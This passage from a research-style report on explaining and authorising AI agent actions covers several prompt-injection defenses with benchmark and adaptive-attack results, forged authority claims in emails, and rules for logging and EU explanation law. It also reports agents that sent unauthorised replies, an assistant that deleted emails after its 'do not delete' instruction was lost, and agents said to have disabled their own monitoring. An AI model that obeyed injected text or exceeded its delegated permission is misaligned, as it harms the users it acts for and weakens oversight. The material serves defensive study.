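This is like a leave-one-out score, except that the second record keeps the document's facts. Because many companies don't provide these probabilities, AttriGuard only checks whether the call reappears. An exact match passes, but if the model calls the same tool with different details, a second model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. AttriGuard doesn't ask the agent for its reasons, since an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may also invent a justification for it.

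They tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. They used 92 tasks and 882 attacks of each of four known kinds, and a sample of 400 attacks from a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The table compares AttriGuard with no defense and with CaMeL, an earlier defense that plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text:

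| Model and defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Time per task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 165 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 0% | 54.3% | 41 seconds |
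| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 0% | 37.0% | 105 seconds |

He et al. report that AttriGuard typically reduces usefulness by about 3%. Gemini's apparent gain amounts to nine tasks and Llama's loss to five, and results vary between runs. Llama lost more on travel tasks, about 20%. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each legitimate call is another chance for a false alarm. AttriGuard also roughly doubled the number of tokens Llama used.

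In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, the share of completed tasks fell from 70.6% to 61.8% when the agent worked from the rewritten text alone, because the rewriting also loses useful details. This approach would take less compute, however.

Known attacks are a fairly easy test because they don't adapt to the defense. When simulated attackers knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Against the other defenses tested, they succeeded in 25% to 82% of cases. In every success against AttriGuard, the attacker's goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task, so the user's request could account for the tool call.

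### Comparing the document with the request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare how much the action depends on the user's request with how much it depends on each untrusted passage. When an agent is about to do something with serious consequences, such as sending money, a small model calculates a leave-one-out score for the request and for each passage. The software divides the scores by the length of the tool call and flags a passage if

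score(passage) > score(request) − τ

where a higher τ makes the defense more cautious, and the default is 0. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged passages, and the agent tries again. The software also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading those passages, since the agent may have repeated the instruction there. Without this precaution, the average share of successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

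CausalArmor lowered the share of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7% on DoomArena, a benchmark in which a model adapts its attacks to the conversation. Without attacks, the agent completed 71.0% of tasks instead of 73.6% and took 38% longer.

CausalArmor assumes that the user's request is normally the strongest influence on a legitimate action. But people often leave the details to a document. With invented probabilities, and 0.90 as the probability of each payment when the agent has both the request and the invoice, the comparison at τ = 0 gives these results:

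| Payment | Probability without the invoice | Probability without the request | Invoice's score | Request's score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480, with the amount also in the request | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.89 | No |
| $480, with the amount only in the invoice | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.50 | 2.89 | Yes |
| $900, on the invoice's instruction | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0 | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same payment, and the member of staff authorized it in both.

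*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 24 matched cases. In one kind of case, the user authorizes a transfer to Alice, and her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate tool. The researchers rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its published description and calculated it with a Llama model and a Gemma model. In all 24 cases, the action scored as more attack-like with both models when the detail came from the tool. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

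They also compared the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as a transfer to someone else. The unauthorized action scored as more attack-like on average, but only by 0.53 and 0.46. The score therefore helps to detect attacks, but a harmless change in the source of a number moved it about twice as far as the loss of authorization did. A cutoff that never flagged an authorized action caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

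A false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin the task. CausalArmor's cleaning model receives the user's request and the proposed call, so it may leave the account number in place. This could explain why CausalArmor loses so little usefulness in its own tests.

AttriGuard should handle these cases better because its rewriting is meant to keep the facts. But when Ahad and colleagues gave it matched actions to check, it blocked 47.1% of the authorized ones and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard passes a call without review if the model proposes exactly the same call after the rewriting, which happened in 57.5% of the unauthorized runs but only 29.2% of the authorized runs.

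In those constructed cases, the researchers had chosen the actions. AttriGuard did better when they let an agent work through 14 benchmark tasks with a conflicting instruction in the retrieved text. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorized one.

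### When the user says "do what the email asks"

Suppose the member of staff tells the agent, "Do what the supplier's email asks," and the email asks for a payment of $480. The instruction is in a retrieved document, as with the $900 payment, but this time the user has told the agent to follow it.

Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, Claude should treat instructions in a shared email as information and decide what to do about them based on guidance from its principals (Anthropic, the business that deploys the model, and the user). On this view, the email has no authority of its own. The agent should pay because the user told it to do what the email asks, and the email supplies the details, as the invoice supplied the amount.

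An account of the agent's reason therefore has to cover both cause and authority. To establish the cause, an investigator finds out which texts changed the action. To establish authority, the investigator finds out who had the right to decide on the action, and whether that person approved it or let a document settle it. In each of these cases, the details of the payment come from the document, and removing it could have much the same effect:

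| Request | Payment | Authority for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | $480, the amount due | The member of staff |
| Pay the invoice | $900, on the invoice's instruction | None |
| Do what the email asks | $480, on the email's instruction | The member of staff, who delegated the details |
| Do what the email asks | The shop's entire bank balance | Doubtful, because the request probably didn't extend this far |

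An action can also have authorization that played little part in causing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in a pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed some authority for the assistant to act and in the other was neutral. The user asked the agent either for a summary, which gave it no permission to send anything, or for a reply. The agent sent an email in these shares of cases:

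| Model | Email | User asked for a summary | User asked for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Neutral | 49.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claims authority | 54.0% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | Neutral | 85.1% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | Claims authority | 88.2% | 99.8% |

When the user wants only a summary, the agent should never send a reply. SecAlign, a Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection, did worse than the original model. Permission raised the rate at which it sent replies by only 12 to 15 percentage points, so it would probably have sent most of its authorized replies without permission too. An investigator who finds permission in the record therefore can't assume that the agent acted because of it. Running the agent again with a request that gives no permission would test whether it did.

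Current defenses handle delegation poorly or exclude it. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets a document fully determine the action, such as asking the agent to complete a to-do list that outsiders can edit. Together, these cases and attacks that involve no tool call made up 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, so the 0% result doesn't cover them. He et al. do include partial delegation. If a user asks the agent to write to Alice when a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise, the page's language may determine which of them gets the message, but the page can't authorize a message to Carol.

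AttriGuard would probably let the agent pay the $480 in the supplier's email, because the request still includes "do what the email asks" after AttriGuard rewrites the email. That would be right if the email is real, but AttriGuard would do the same with a forged one. The AttriGuard paper acknowledges that causal attribution can't establish whether the content is authentic. CausalArmor might flag the payment even if the email is real, because the email supplies nearly all the details.

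*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defense that marks text as data so that the model doesn't treat it as instructions. However, if a developer tells the model to follow the steps in a document, the model carries them out with the developer's full authority. The training data contained no examples of a developer giving a document only limited authority. In one test, the model had to follow a procedure without producing a certain string, although the procedure would produce it. The model behaved one way on four of six nearly identical versions and the other way on two.

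People rarely state the limits of what they delegate to an agent, and the agent may not be able to check whether a claim of authority is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse legitimate refunds, and one that believes them all will pay fraudulent ones. They argue that no fixed rule can avoid both errors. If the record contains only the email, an investigator can't tell whether the refund was approved either, and may have to ask the head of the department.

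Agents can also misjudge how far a permission extends even when no one has planted an instruction. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as granting wider permission, and it had no satisfying explanation for this.

The shop can test how its agent interprets a delegation by running it on a copy of the payment system that moves no money. In each test, the shop tells the agent to do what the supplier's email asks, but changes the email. The first version asks for the usual $480, the second for ten times as much, and the third for a change to the supplier's bank details. If the agent complies every time, it is treating the request as unlimited permission. The developer can then add a limit to the system prompt or require a person to approve anything beyond the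 usual payment.

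## Recording and reporting the basis

An investigator can rerun the agent only if someone has kept the context the model had at the time. The shop may have edited D1 since the refund, and the company that hosts the model may have replaced it with a newer one. The shop's software therefore has to save the following while the agent is working:

- the exact context at each step, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions;
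- the text of every search result as the model received it, and the version of the document it came from;
- every summary that compaction produced, together with the text it replaced;
- the model's exact version and its sampling settings, such as the temperature and any random seed;
- everything the model wrote, with log-probabilities if the API provides them.

A link to D1 isn't enough, because the model may have received only a snippet of the page. The record will also contain customers' messages and order details, so the shop has to limit who can read it.

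### Why a replay can differ from the original

With a full record, the software around the model can repeat its part exactly by returning the same tool results in the same order. But Shah treats the model as the one component that no record can make predictable, so Causal Agent Replay stores the model's original output and measures how often new runs match it.

A hosted model can produce different text from the same context even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. This is because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When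 two tokens are almost equally probable, these tiny differences can change which one the software picks, and everything after that token may differ too. Shah found that a local model produced identical output on replay when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

A single replay of a hosted model therefore proves little. Suppose the shop replays the refund 100 times with all three documents, and the agent pays in 90 of them. The developer then removes D1, runs the agent once and gets a refusal. The missing page may not be the cause, because one run in ten ends in a refusal even with D1 present. Shah therefore reports an action-match rate, the share of replays in which the agent takes the original action. The developer needs this rate for the original context and for each altered version. Alternating between the versions is best, since a change on the host's servers could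 otherwise look like an effect of the page.

A low match rate belongs in the report as well. If the agent issued the refund in only 5 of 100 replays, chance played a large part in the original decision.

### Tracking text from outside the agent

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, describe software that builds part of such a record automatically. It runs beside the agent, receives a copy of the messages, search results, tool results and memory notes, and looks for the source of each output sentence. It needs no access to the model's weights and never runs the model again. For each sentence, it takes four steps:

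1. It compares every word in the sentence with every word in each input document, using vectors that represent the words' meanings.
2. It finds the best-matching passage in each document.
3. It compares the whole sentence with each of these passages and picks the document with the most similar one.
4. It records the similarity as its confidence in that source, and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

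The score for a passage in the second step is

score = (average best match for each word in the sentence) × √(length of the passage)

Text the agent wrote earlier keeps the sources it inherited, so a match with the agent's note about the refund period could lead back to D1.

In one recorded session, the software attributed a sentence 72% to the user's message and 28% to the model. These percentages measure resemblance, not causal influence. If the model takes the 60-day rule from D1 and rewords it heavily, the similarity falls and the model's share rises, even though the rule came from D1. Between D1 and D2, the software would pick whichever page was worded more like the refund message. Hou and colleagues want to show operators which inputs caused which outputs, but they never remove an input to see what changes. Their method is better suited to finding supporting text and choosing inputs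 for a removal test.

In a test on answers to 10 questions in Chinese, the software had to decide whether each sentence came from the user's message, a web page or the model. It was right for 66% to 79% of the sentences, depending on which model had written them. A slower version that compared each output sentence with every input sentence was right for only 41% to 57%. A web page had thousands of sentences and the user's message two or three, so the page was more likely to contain a close match by chance. These figures are rough because the labels came from a fourth model's answers to the same questions. In replayed sessions of 3 to 40 turns, the software averaged 55% to 63% accuracy and took one to two seconds per turn.

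The record should include what a summary dropped. Hou and colleagues mention an incident in which an AI assistant with access to a mailbox reportedly deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction "do not delete". If the record included the earlier context, an investigator could restore the instruction, rerun the assistant on a copy of the mailbox and count how often it still deleted the emails.

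The incident helped motivate LMLineage, but Hou and colleagues didn't trace it themselves. Matching output sentences to their sources wouldn't reveal a missing instruction, but the software marks each compaction on a timeline, so an investigator would know where to look.

Another proposal is a gentler form of compaction. When no output sentence has matched a document for two turns, the software replaces that document with a sentence or two and leaves the user's instructions alone. In 10 constructed sessions that changed topic halfway through, it identified the outdated document 30% of the time and never picked the wrong one, though 10 sessions are too few to rule out such errors. Ordinary compaction still runs when the context gets too long, so an instruction such as "do not delete" could be lost.

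### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends on the question and the investigator's access to the model. The figures below are approximate counts of model runs. Support checks use a separate and usually smaller model, so their figures count runs of that model instead.

| Access | Support | Causal contribution | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Entailment check: one short run per claim and document | Remove or edit documents and count the outcomes: about 20 runs per version for a large effect, nearly 700 for a small one | Read the record, then rerun with a request that gives no permission: 20 to 700 runs per version |
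| Log-probabilities of a fixed output | The same check | Leave-one-out: one run per document, plus one. ContextCite: 32 or more. All combinations of three documents: 8 | Compare the effect of the request with that of each document: one run for each, plus one |
| Full weights | The same check | Path patching, to find which of two copies the model used: often thousands of runs | No further test, because weights can't show who had the right to decide |

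When the question is causal contribution, an investigator can predict the effect of editing the documents from the agent's outputs alone, provided they can pay for the runs and have a mock refund tool.

### A completed report

Suppose that the shop tests five versions of the search results, runs each 100 times, and gets counts that match the probabilities in the earlier example. Its report could look like this:

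| What to report | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the policy pages lead the agent to refund this 45-day-old order? |
| Alternative | Refusing the refund |
| Unit tested | Whole documents |
| All documents present | 90 refunds in 100 runs |
| No-document baseline | 20 refunds in 100 runs |
| D1 and D2 both removed | 20 refunds, a fall of 70 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 58 to 78) |
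| Only D1 removed | 90 refunds, no change (95% confidence interval: a fall of 9 points to a rise of 9) |
| Only D2 removed | 90 refunds, no change (the same interval) |
| Citation | D2 supports the 60-day rule, so the citation is correct. It is incomplete because D1 contains the same rule and either page was enough. |
| Not tested | Which page the model took "60" from, why it pays 20% of the time without either page, and what it would do if the pages gave a 30-day limit |

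After 100 runs of each version, the shop can say that neither page was needed for a high refund rate, but the intervals for the single pages are too wide to rule out that removing one of them lowers the rate by a few points.

For a reader who wants a short summary, the shop could write, "The two policy pages together raised the chance of this refund from about 20% to about 90%. Either page alone was enough. The agent cited the FAQ page, but we don't know which page it took the figure from."

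It would be misleading to write, "The agent granted the refund because the FAQ page allows refunds for 60 days." The page does allow them, and the agent did cite it. But a developer who read this explanation might delete the page (D2) to stop such refunds, and the agent would still grant them 90 times out of 100. The explanation also omits the refunds that the agent grants with no policy page at all.

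### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company bases a decision solely on automated processing and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Granting a refund is unlikely to qualify, but refusing one might if enough money were at stake.

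The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what this right includes. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy, although the assessment had found the opposite.

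The Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the actual result differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had given her, the company had to explain how the actual result came about. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision.

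The ruling requires an explanation of causes, meaning the criteria and personal data that the decision relied on. A justification written afterwards wouldn't meet this requirement if the system had reached the decision differently. The explanation doesn't have to prove that the decision was right, which the person can then dispute.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The shop's report doesn't contain this, because the shop varied the documents and kept the order's age at 45 days. To explain a refusal, it would need to vary the age. If the agent pays out on orders up to 60 days old and refuses at 61, the shop can tell a customer with a 70-day-old order that the request came ten days too late. The customer doesn't need to know which of two identical pages the model used.

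A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling its system prompt a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision-making and of the decision's "main elements". The right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, so an ordinary refund agent probably falls outside it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

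The system's role is a causal question about what the AI contributed to the decision. Article 86 doesn't specify whether "main elements" means the facts and rules that produced the decision or the grounds that justify it. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That favors including both, because a person may want to argue that the system used the wrong facts or that the rule was a bad one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law gives no right to an explanation, and the research program AlgoSoc expects the GDPR to limit the article's practical importance.

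The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not Article 86, which has therefore applied since the Act's general starting date, August 2, 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, while a person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

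The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement was postponed and now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products, for example as a safety component. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

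Article 12 requires a log to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but not causes or justifying grounds. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of use and the input data that led to a match. A log of times and tool calls might therefore satisfy Article 12 without containing the text of D1 or D2, which an investigator would need to rerun the refund.
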